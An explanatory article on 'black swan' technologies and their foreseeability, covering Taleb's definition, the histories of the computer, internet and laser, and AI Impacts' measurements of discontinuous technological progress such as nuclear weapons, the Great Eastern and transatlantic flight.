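# Black swan technologies: which transformative technologies can be foreseen

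## What makes a technology a black swan

A black swan technology is one with very large effects that informed people did not expect. Many important technologies do not fit that description. Writers and engineers described some inventions generations before anyone built them, and other inventions that experts promised for decades have come late or not at all. The term is therefore part of a wider question, important to investors and governments as well as historians, about how much anyone can know about an invention before it arrives.

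The Roman poet Juvenal used a black swan as an image of extreme rarity when Europeans knew only white swans, and sixteenth-century Londoners used the phrase for an impossibility. Dutch sailors then saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, built a theory of history around the term in *The Black Swan* (2007). Its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, defines a black swan as an event with three attributes: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and after it happens, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, had already attributed these explanations to hindsight bias, because people remember the past as a compressed story in which events look less random than they were.

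In a footnote to the prologue of *The Black Swan*, Taleb adds that a highly expected event that fails to happen is also a black swan. By that definition, a widely expected invention that never arrives would qualify, at least for the people who had staked money or careers on it.

In another footnote, Taleb says the most severe mistake is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for all observers. His example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Inventions also surprise some people and not others. The atomic bomb astonished the world in August 1945, but not the physicists who had built it. Whether a technology is a black swan also depends on the date. An engineer might have thought a pocket computer with a telephone in it fantastic in 1950 but overdue in 2000. Calling a technology a black swan is therefore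 incomplete without saying for whom and when, which lists of examples usually leave out. *Dispatches from Extremistan*, Stewart Brand's summary of a talk by Taleb, lists the personal computer and Google alongside Viagra, the Beatles and Harry Potter.

Restricting the observers to informed people helps, since somebody is always surprised. In *Recognizing When Black Swans Aren't*, an essay for the Society of Actuaries, Werther (2013) goes further and reserves the term for events that "really are unpredictable using current assessment and forecasting methods". He thinks people wrongly apply it to many events that are merely large and rare. His test is harder to pass, because experts may fail to expect something they could have predicted if they had looked. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to work out afterwards what the best methods of the day would have found, and hindsight biases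 that judgment.

### Four things under one label

People who call a technology a black swan may mean that its capability suddenly jumped, that its adoption suddenly jumped, that nobody saw it coming, or that it changed the world. Capability is what a technology can do on some stated scale, such as speed or temperature, and adoption is how widely people use it. Surprise depends on what observers expected. Each of the four can occur with almost none of the others.

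A technology can make a large leap in capability without being a black swan. When the Burj Khalifa opened in Dubai in 2010, it raised the record for the world's tallest building from 508 metres to 828. But its developers had advertised for years that it would set a record, buildings of that height have remained extremely rare, and it changed little about life outside Dubai.

Millions of households in the United States acquired digital converter boxes in time for June 2009, when full-power television stations stopped broadcasting in analogue. Adoption jumped, but the boxes broke no technical record, Congress had legislated for the change years earlier, and most viewers carried on watching the same programmes.

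The quasicrystal was a surprise that has had little practical effect. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an alloy whose atoms showed a symmetry that textbooks ruled out for crystals. Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel prizes, refused to believe it. Shechtman won a Nobel prize for the discovery in 2011, but the materials have found only modest uses. Of the four examples, this is the most like the discovery of the actual black swan, which Taleb remarks might have interested only a few ornithologists.

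A technology's effect can also grow very large without a jump or much surprise, and the black swan label is most misleading in these cases. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, reviewing Taleb's book for Times Higher Education, counted the extraordinary growth in the power of computers among the "positive" black swans. Yet that growth came through a long run of fairly regular doublings, and Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, had published a forecast of it in 1965. Chips spread into offices, cars and kitchens over decades.

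The size of a technology's effect deserves separate treatment for a statistical reason. Physics World's *In search of the black swans* describes how the returns on new biotechnology drugs and the royalties on university patents follow a power law, in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. Taleb calls domains of this kind, such as personal wealth, Extremistan, and contrasts them with Mediocristan, where no single case can shift the average much, as with human height. But a skewed distribution does not by itself make the winners a surprise to everyone. A university can be quite sure that a handful of its patents will earn most of the money without knowing which ones, while an inventor who works there may have a very good idea.

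### What there is to foresee

A technology can surprise forecasters in some ways and not in others. They can be right or wrong about whether it will exist, when it will arrive, and how it will affect society, which includes who will use it, for what, and what that use will displace.

The smartphone shows that people can foresee a technology and much of its effect yet misjudge its timing. *The Media Lab*, Brand's 1987 book about the MIT research laboratory, returns several times to the idea of a pocket-sized computer. *Timing Technology*, an essay on the book's forecasts, credits the visionaries of the time with seeing how transformative such a device would be. Enthusiasts praised the coming smartphone throughout the 1990s and early 2000s, but the phones on sale were, in the essay's judgement, jokes that people used almost entirely for voice calls. The promise started to come true only in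 the mid-2000s. Someone who invested in the idea in 1995 would probably have lost their money.

*NassimNicholasTaleb IBMTalk*, a listener's notes on one of Taleb's lectures, reports that Taleb called the computer a black swan "for a different reason than predicted", since it spread for reasons other than its power to compute. On this account, people knew the machine was possible but were wrong about what it would be used for.

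### The computer, the internet and the laser

Taleb writes in the prologue that "almost no discovery, no technologies of note, came from design and planning". In his account, tinkerers try many things and keep what works. MindBlog's *Future discoveries* (2007) quotes him at length on this point, including his view that such domains thrive on uncertainty because a failed trial does little harm and a lucky one brings a large gain. He adds that hindsight hides the role of luck. Econlib's notes on an interview with him (2007) record the argument that people mostly failed to find what they were looking for and found most things by accident, with Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in mould as the standard example.

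His examples are the computer, the internet and the laser, which he holds to have been unplanned and unpredicted. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Black swans and Silicon Valley, or the unimaginable impact of the network*, a blogger's account of the book, gives the same list with the personal computer in place of the computer, but says that nobody could have predicted the *impact* of the three inventions. The blogger asks how anyone could have got from a military research network to MySpace, the iPod and YouTube. Whether anyone foresaw the inventions themselves is a separate question, on which people who worked on them left written evidence.

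The computer has the longest record of written predictions. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer with a store to hold numbers, a mill to work on them and punched cards to carry the instructions. He never completed it. In his 1864 memoirs he wrote that such an engine, once built, would necessarily guide the future course of science, and he supposed that half a century might pass before anyone tried again without the help of his papers. Working general-purpose computers were built in the 1940s. Ada Lovelace, who published notes on the engine in 1843, saw further than Babbage in one respect, suggesting that it could operate on things other than numbers and might compose music.

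Taleb has since written that nobody at first knew what to do with computers, and that they took off only when people found them good for word processing. The first claim is hard to accept, because the United States Army paid for ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers, to produce artillery firing tables. The second is more plausible, since neither Babbage nor the Army was thinking of office letters.

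The internet is a harder case for Taleb. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in which he imagined that within ten or fifteen years computer centres would take over the functions of libraries, with fast communication lines connecting them to one another and leased wires connecting them to individual users. Two years later he took charge of the computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, and in 1963 he sent his grantees a memo half-jokingly addressed to the members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". His successors built the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and connected its first sites in 1969. By then Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had started the ARPANET project, had also predicted that online communities would form around common interests rather than location. The network is therefore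 a strong example of a planned technology. But Licklider did not predict the collapse of newspaper advertising, and for a newspaper publisher in 1990 the internet may well have been a black swan.

Physicists raced each other to build the laser. In the early 1950s, Charles Townes and his colleagues built the maser, which does with microwaves what a laser does with light. In 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote the word "laser" in a notebook along with rough calculations and some possible uses. The next year Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a paper on how to extend the maser to visible light, and Theodore Maiman had a working laser in May 1960. Informed people foresaw that the laser would be built and, to within a couple of years, when. They were much worse at foreseeing its uses. According to Townes, the patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm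 of the American telephone company, at first saw no point in a patent because light had never mattered to communications. Once the laser existed, some people called it a solution in search of a problem. Most of the world's long-distance data now travels as laser light through glass fibre.

Someone therefore foresaw each of the three inventions, so "unpredicted" is wrong if it refers to their existence. Predictions of their timing were mixed, off by a couple of years at most for the laser and by decades for the computer. Taleb's case is much stronger for their effects, which depended on other inventions and on millions of future users. He could also fairly object that Babbage and Licklider are famous because they turned out to be right. A search of old papers will usually turn up someone who made a correct prediction, but people who were just as confident about machines that never came are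 much harder to find. The documents therefore can't establish whether a reader in 1960 should have believed Licklider over his rivals.

### Neighbouring terms

A grey swan is a rare and consequential event that people can at least conceive of and perhaps roughly model. Some writers put COVID-19 in this class, but Taleb called it a white swan because he thought a pandemic was certain to happen eventually.

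Wild cards come from scenario planning, where practitioners add an unlikely, high-impact event to a plan to test whether the plan would still work. They can only use events that someone has already imagined.

The physicist Didier Sornette introduced the term "dragon kings" for events so extreme that they fall outside the power law that fits the other large events in their class. He attributes them to special mechanisms, which he argues can sometimes give warning.

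The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The term refers only to a technology's effect, so a technology could be a black ball even if people had foreseen it for fifty years.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

A trend is the path a measurement has followed over time, and extrapolation is forecasting by continuing that path. The forecast depends on how the forecaster continues it. If a machine's speed was 100 units in 2000 and 200 in 2010, a forecaster who adds the same amount each decade will predict 300 for 2020, while one who multiplies by the same factor will predict 400. Growth by a constant factor is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is why so many charts of technology use one. Both forecasters assume that whatever drove the trend will keep driving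 it. Taleb's best-known illustration of how this assumption can fail is a turkey that grows more confident of the farmer's kindness with every daily feeding, until the farmer kills it just before Thanksgiving.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of comparable cases. If 10 of 100 similar projects reached the market, the base rate is 10 per cent, and a forecaster who gives the next one 60 per cent ought to have a reason. Arguments about skill need base rates too. To show that prediction is possible, Werther points to stock analysts who have won "Best on the Street" status six, seven or eight times. Their record may reflect skill, but we can't rule out luck without knowing how many analysts competed and for how many years. Hoare notes that when outcomes follow a power law, adding or removing a few cases can disturb the average. A forecaster may therefore know fairly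 well how often inventions succeed and still have a poor idea of what the next success will be worth.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. A person who answers every question with the base rate may be perfectly calibrated without ever identifying which events will happen. Measuring calibration also requires a long list of forecasts, including the failed ones, and the pioneers of computing did not supply one. Licklider's "ten or fifteen years" was a single forecast with no stated probability.

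## How to measure whether a technology arrived abruptly

Historians rarely know what people expected of an invention, but they can often find out how well its predecessors performed. Extrapolating from that record gives a crude prediction, and the further the invention exceeds that prediction, the more abruptly it arrived. This method compares capability, or occasionally adoption, and cannot show whether anybody was surprised.

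AI Impacts, a research project, spent several years making such comparisons to learn whether artificial intelligence might improve suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of pyramids to the energy of particle accelerators. The researchers expressed every jump in years. If a trend would have reached some value in 1950 and a new machine reached it in 1900, the jump was 50 years.

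### Turning a record into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers looked for abrupt progress. They began by choosing a metric, and most technologies have several possible metrics. For cotton gins, which strip the seeds from cotton fibre, the metric could be the pounds of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of workers injured. They then looked for the best value known at each date, which gives the frontier. They left out many suggested technologies because they could find no usable data.

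Next, a researcher decided whether progress before each new record looked linear (growing by a constant amount each year) or exponential (multiplying by a constant factor each year). The researchers leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases and towards linear when the curve did not bend upwards. The researcher also decided how far back the relevant trend reached, then calculated the average rate between its first and last points, without fitting a line to the points in between. If two records in a row were far ahead of the trend, the researchers recognised a new, faster trend and compared the third record with that.

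The size of the jump is the progress since the last record, divided by the annual rate, minus the years that have passed in the meantime:

- Linear trend: jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ annual gain − years elapsed
- Exponential trend: jump in years = ln(new record ÷ old record) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth) − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measurement has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Suppose instead that the measurement had been growing by 2 per cent a year. The same gain would then take about 14.5 years, and the jump would be only about 9.5 years.

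That second jump would not count, because AI Impacts records only discontinuities of at least ten years. It calls those under 100 years moderate and the rest large. Subtracting the elapsed time also means that a technology can make no progress for a century, catch up with its earlier trend in an afternoon and still have no discontinuity.

The last step is to judge by eye whether the discontinuity is robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calls a discontinuity robust if the new record lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A short, sparse or erratic trend is so uncertain that even a very large measured discontinuity may mean little. The Eiffel Tower, for instance, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but Grace does not count it as robust. For nearly four thousand years before Lincoln Cathedral,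 nobody had built anything taller than the tallest pyramid, and after such a standstill even an ordinary gain in height equals thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate.

### The atomic bomb as a worked example

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. According to Grace, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

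Explosives had gone from 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years. On an exponential trend, that is one doubling every 500 years. The bomb took them from 2 to 4,500, which is a little over 11 more doublings and would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. On a linear trend, explosives had gained 0.0015 points a year, so the bomb's gain of about 4,498 points was equal to some 3 million years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around seven thousand years of progress, assuming an exponential trend. This differs from the estimate above mostly because that estimate used rounded inputs. AI Impacts' data run from about 800 to 1942, and spreading the two doublings over those 1,142 years alone raises the estimate to about 6,400. If anything, the paper understates the jump, because it divides the bomb's power by the weight of the whole weapon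 but the power of chemical explosives by the weight of the explosive alone.

The choice of curve changes the size of the jump by a factor of more than 500, but the jump is far above 100 years and clearly robust on any of these assumptions. Chemical bonds hold too little energy for chemists ever to have caught up, so none of the figures is a forecast of when they would have.

### What AI Impacts found

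The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Grace prefers to count the events that produced them, because anyone can define endless variations on a metric and a single invention can break records in many of them. There were 63 such events. Ten produced a robust jump of more than a century, five produced a smaller robust jump, and the other 48 produced jumps that were not robust.

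| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC) | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern (1858) | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
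| Paris Gun (First World War) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge (1931) | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
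| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (1987) | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these changed the world and others hardly mattered. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so by Grace's reckoning a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The jump of 2,085 years depends on the researchers' choice to measure a 140-character message.

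AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 12 of the trends it examined, or 32 per cent. (Grace's post gives the total as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but the percentage rounds to 32 either way.) On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a discontinuity in any given year. At that rate, someone who followed a single technology for 50 years would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one.

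This average gives each trend the same weight, however many years it covers. When AI Impacts instead pooled the years of all the trends, the rate of discontinuities was only about 0.02 per cent a year, but that figure depends heavily on how many thousands of poorly documented ancient years one includes. Any yearly rate for technology in general is therefore a rough estimate.

Large robust jumps supplied 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, and 38 per cent in the trends that had at least one such jump. Even in those trends, most of the progress came from smaller gains or from big jumps that Grace did not consider robust.

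Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. After that, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

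If the pattern is real, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect progress to stay faster than before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone ought to check. Part of it may come from the method. The first record in a steeper trend will often lie well above the old trend, so the same change may count as both a discontinuity and a change of pace.

### Famous inventions that did not jump

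AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in American syphilis deaths or cases, although many people think of penicillin as a sudden breakthrough and syphilis was one of the main diseases it treated. Deaths became much rarer around the time penicillin was introduced, but Grace points out that the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. A tentative reading of the medical literature suggests that penicillin was not much better at curing patients than the drug it replaced. It was far less unpleasant to take, so more people probably completed their treatment.

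The earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", was a large advance on mercury, and doctors had also begun to treat syphilis by infecting patients with malaria. Syphilis treatment was already improving very quickly when penicillin arrived. But syphilis is only one of the infections penicillin treats, and a researcher who had chosen another might have found a jump.

The printing press is a similar case. The real price of books in England fell steeply after its invention, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment. The second fall therefore does not stand out in the short surviving record. Estimates of the number of books produced in western Europe do show a jump of more than a century ahead of trend. Grace gives this little weight because the estimates are a hundred or fifty years apart, and the gaps around printing are not much larger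 than those in neighbouring centuries. Printing had a clearer effect on the pace of growth, as the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but this estimate is not robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like much bigger advances, though the records are poor and may omit intermediate machines. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path afterward. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in particle accelerator energy, telecommunications capacity or chess program ratings.

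This doesn't make the inventions less important. The number of books in Europe doubled every 43 years, which made Europe a very different place, even if no single decade broke the trend.

### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

In the explosives example, the curve changed only the size of the jump, but for the Great Eastern it can also change the conclusion about whether the technology arrived abruptly. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed this iron passenger ship, which was 211 metres long and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat at its launch in 1858.

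AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This looks reasonable, because the biggest ship in the world three years earlier was only about 4 per cent larger than the biggest warship. *Historic trends in ship size* assumes exponential growth and puts the jump at 416 years of growth on the earlier trend by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years by the weight of water the ship displaced.

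But the warships had not grown exponentially. Their growth kept speeding up, and a hyperbola fits them better:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. One divided by the cube of the tonnage fell along a roughly straight line that would reach zero in about 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. Extrapolating the curve from 1858 therefore gives ships of any size within 11 years, so no ship launched that year, however large, could have been more than 11 years early by tonnage. The Great Eastern's jump is 11 years by tonnage and 13 by displacement.

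The Great Eastern was far ahead of other ships, but the data can't support a precise figure for how far. Its small departure from the hyperbola is poor evidence of gradual progress, because the hyperbola's forecast was impossible and was about to fail completely. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901. Measured against the exponential, even the warships jump by more than ten years on 11 occasions, which suggests that this curve was too slow for the period and that 400 years is too high.

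Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who looked into the ship independently, arrives at about 40 years in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, based on a different measure. He counted the years until another ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length, a count nobody could have made in 1858. The count also depends on when later shipbuilders chose to build a longer ship, and they had good reason not to imitate Brunel. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cables, including the second one in the table.

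Sempere's figures for travelling round the world show how much the size of a jump depends on the scale used to measure progress. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. Under AI Impacts' ten-year rule, the flight would count as a jump only by the second measure. The first is also less sensible here, because a straight line through falling travel times eventually predicts negative travel times.

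A technology can improve smoothly and still come as a shock to many people. British admirals had watched warships grow for two centuries, but Japan had largely closed itself to foreign shipping and encountered the result all at once when American steam warships arrived in 1853. A common objection to research on discontinuities is that a specialist may find a number that rose steadily for decades, but that number was no help to people who had never heard of it. The objection is sound, but it concerns surprise, which these measurements leave out.

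### Why the choice of metric matters more

The results also depend on which quality of a technology someone measures. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they came to the technology's main purpose. A "feature" is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. A "value proxy" also accounts for costs.

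The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. None of the six trends in overall product performance or the three value proxies had a large discontinuity. Three value proxies are too few to tell us much, and Grace warns that jumps in them would have been hard to detect.

Whether the atomic bomb counts as abrupt may depend on whether one measures a feature or value. Its power for a given weight was thousands of years ahead of the trend, but its power for a given cost may not have been ahead at all. AI Impacts estimates that an extra Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT it could replace. The same energy from TNT cost about $10,400 in 2014 dollars, at 1920 prices. Including the factories and research raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000.

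These numbers are rough. The cost of a bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot before take-off what his cargo was worth, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The price of TNT excludes the casing, the fuse and the other parts needed to make a weapon. The project had too few earlier prices to calculate a trend, so one can conclude only that no jump in cost-effectiveness is visible.

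AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason for the difference. People search hard for improvements in the things they care about most and usually find many small ones, so progress in those things may be smoother. A feature that matters less can be neglected until someone has a reason to improve it. The Paris Gun, whose makers gave up accuracy and destructive power for range, fits this explanation, as does the Great Eastern. It remains a conjecture, because features are also the easiest things to measure, and the people who suggested cases may have noticed jumps in them more readily.

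Even an astonishing record in one feature may leave a technology's overall value close to its existing trend. This caution is more useful to a forecaster than the argument about curves.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts used a non-random sample of trends. It gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and partly by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. It also advertised for suggestions, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project would pay between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example. The researchers then favoured cases with clear data and left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

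Trends chosen because they are suspected of containing a jump will show discontinuities more often than technological trends in general. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. The bound is loose because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those years.

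Sempere tried to avoid the problem by taking technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which were not compiled with discontinuities in mind. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records his ratings. Of 50 technologies, he thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24 per cent of the list.

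Sempere's standard was looser than that of AI Impacts, since he mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgement. He assumed that about a third of his 12 big cases would prove large and robust on closer examination, which leaves about 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of his technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as big, and AI Impacts had found a large robust jump in three. That is consistent with his guess of a third, but eight cases are too few to confirm it.

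He then estimated how often a jump occurs in a technology that has one at some point. He left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average wait for a jump was 88 years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance each year. Multiplying this by the chance of about one in ten that a technology has a large robust jump at all gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the average wait would have been 1,055 years if he had counted from the first mention of each technology.

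Sempere also thinks that AI Impacts' robustness test excludes too much, and he is puzzled that printing fails it. His objection has some merit, because good data are scarcest for old technologies and new kinds of technology. Requiring a clear earlier trend will therefore exclude some real jumps as well as false ones.

Aviation shows the difference between the two approaches. Sempere rates it as a big discontinuity because of the Wright brothers, whom he considers more analytical and capable than anyone before them. AI Impacts' trend in airspeed begins in 1903, the year of the Wrights' first powered flight, and its only discontinuity is the Fairey Delta 2, more than half a century later. The Wrights' flight could not have counted as a discontinuity in that trend, because AI Impacts needs at least two earlier records to calculate a rate and there were none before the first aeroplane.

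The method can therefore show that a new technology overtook an old one on a scale they share, as when the telegraph overtook ships. It does not work for the first machine to do something entirely new, which is a serious limitation for finding black swans. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a broader scale, such as the speed of travel by any means, but then the answer again depends on the choice of scale.

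### Progress in steps

Researchers in marketing and innovation have approached the same question by studying what ordinary progress looks like. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported in 2005 that 14 technologies had improved in irregular steps, with sharp gains after long periods of no change. This contradicted the popular S-curve theory, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then slowly again as it approaches its limits.

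Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the idea into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They collected 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer printers and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded how well the best product on sale performed on the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as the light a lamp gives for each watt of power.

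One part of the model estimates the time until a technology's next improvement, and the other estimates the size of that improvement. Each estimate combines what is typical of all the technologies with the technology's own history, then adjusts for circumstances such as the number of competitors. When the researchers held back the most recent five years of each record and tried to predict them, the model did better than traditional smooth curves. Technologies that had gone a long time between improvements tended to have large ones, while more competition was associated with smaller improvements and longer gaps between them.

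Sood and colleagues count any improvement in the best product, however small, as a step, so finding many steps doesn't show that discontinuities are common. Companies release products on particular dates, so nearly every record of the best product will look like a staircase. AI Impacts requires a much larger jump, and it subtracts the progress expected since the previous improvement. Suppose lamp efficiency has been rising by 20 units at once every ten years, an average of 2 units a year. Sood and colleagues would count each jump as a step, but AI Impacts would measure a discontinuity of zero.

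Sood and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the trends that people measure jumps against. People quote several versions of Moore's law, the rule that the density of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. Doubling every year multiplies performance by about 1,000 in a decade, but doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 100. A chip 1,000 times better than its predecessor of ten years before would be on time by the first version and five years early by the second.

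## Why progress jumps, and which jumps show in advance

Many large jumps have causes that built up slowly and in public. Someone who studied only the current record would have missed these causes, because the technology about to break the record had not yet appeared in it. Other jumps came from a secret decision or a new discovery, and outsiders had little evidence that they were coming.

### A barrier on another scale

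For most of the nineteenth century, steamships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and they got faster gradually. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, crossings took more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the liner with the fastest crossing in regular service.

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified Vickers Vimy bomber. The flight took about 16 hours at an average of 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner.

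Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they affected the Atlantic speed record. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. (Even this comparison favours the aeroplane, since it sets a brief top speed against an average over thousands of miles.) But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. When their range finally matched the width of the ocean, the record jumped to the speed they had built up over those years.

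The size of this kind of jump depends on how long the barrier lasts. Suppose an old technology scores 100 and improves by 1 per cent a year, while a new one scores 10 and improves by 20 per cent a year. With no barrier, the new technology overtakes the old one in the fourteenth year, by a small margin. If a barrier keeps it from competing until year 25, it enters with a score of about 954 against the old technology's 128. That jump equals about 200 years of progress at the old technology's rate, even though both technologies improved steadily throughout.

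An ocean is an especially sharp barrier because crossing only part of it is worth so little. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew had reached Europe by air in several hops. Their longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, longer than a liner would have taken. Four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities involved how fast something could cross the Atlantic.

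A careful observer could have forecast the size of the 1919 jump quite well. Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought* (2017) dates the story from 1913. That year, the Daily Mail offered a large cash prize for a transatlantic flight, so its owners evidently thought the feat was within reach. Racing aeroplanes could already exceed 120 miles per hour, about the speed of Alcock and Brown's 1919 crossing. The date was harder to forecast because it depended on how quickly range improved. The war suspended the competition but also brought funding for long-range bombers, and several crews were ready to try within months of the armistice.

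### A fast trend behind a slow one

When a fast-improving technology overtakes a slow one and nothing has kept it from competing, the record starts to rise faster but does not jump. It follows the old technology's curve until the two cross, then the new one's. A jump also requires a barrier that keeps the new technology out at first. In the case of the intercontinental missile, overcoming that barrier required enormous speed.

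A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so it follows roughly the path of a thrown ball. On a flat Earth without air resistance, suppose it leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ, with g for the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). Then:

- Time in the air = 2v sin θ ÷ g
- Speed over the ground = v cos θ
- Range R = v² sin 2θ ÷ g

For a given launch speed, the missile travels farthest at a launch angle θ of 45 degrees, where sin 2θ equals 1. At that angle, reaching a range R requires a launch speed of √(gR), and the missile's horizontal speed is √(gR) × cos 45°, or √(gR/2).

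The narrowest useful crossing of the Atlantic is about 2,600 kilometres. For that distance, the formula gives a ground speed of about 3,570 metres per second, or 6,900 knots, and a flight of about 12 minutes. Any missile with just enough range for the crossing would be more than twenty times as fast as the previous record of 288 knots, set in 1945 by the Lockheed Constellation, a propeller airliner.

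An engineer could lower a missile's ground speed by firing it more steeply, but it would need a faster launch to cover the same distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots over the ground to avoid a jump of more than 100 years. Launched at 45 degrees, a missile with that ground speed would land within 300 kilometres. To cross 2,600 kilometres, it would have to go almost straight up. In the same simplified model, that would take about four and a half times as much energy as a 45-degree launch over the same distance, and the missile would arrive later, so no military engineer would choose it.

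The Soviet R-7 missile made the first successful intercontinental missile flight in August 1957. AI Impacts puts its speed at about 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years, but is confident only that the missile averaged at least 5,000 knots. The same simple physics gives a speed close to the higher figure for the longer distance from Russia to the United States.

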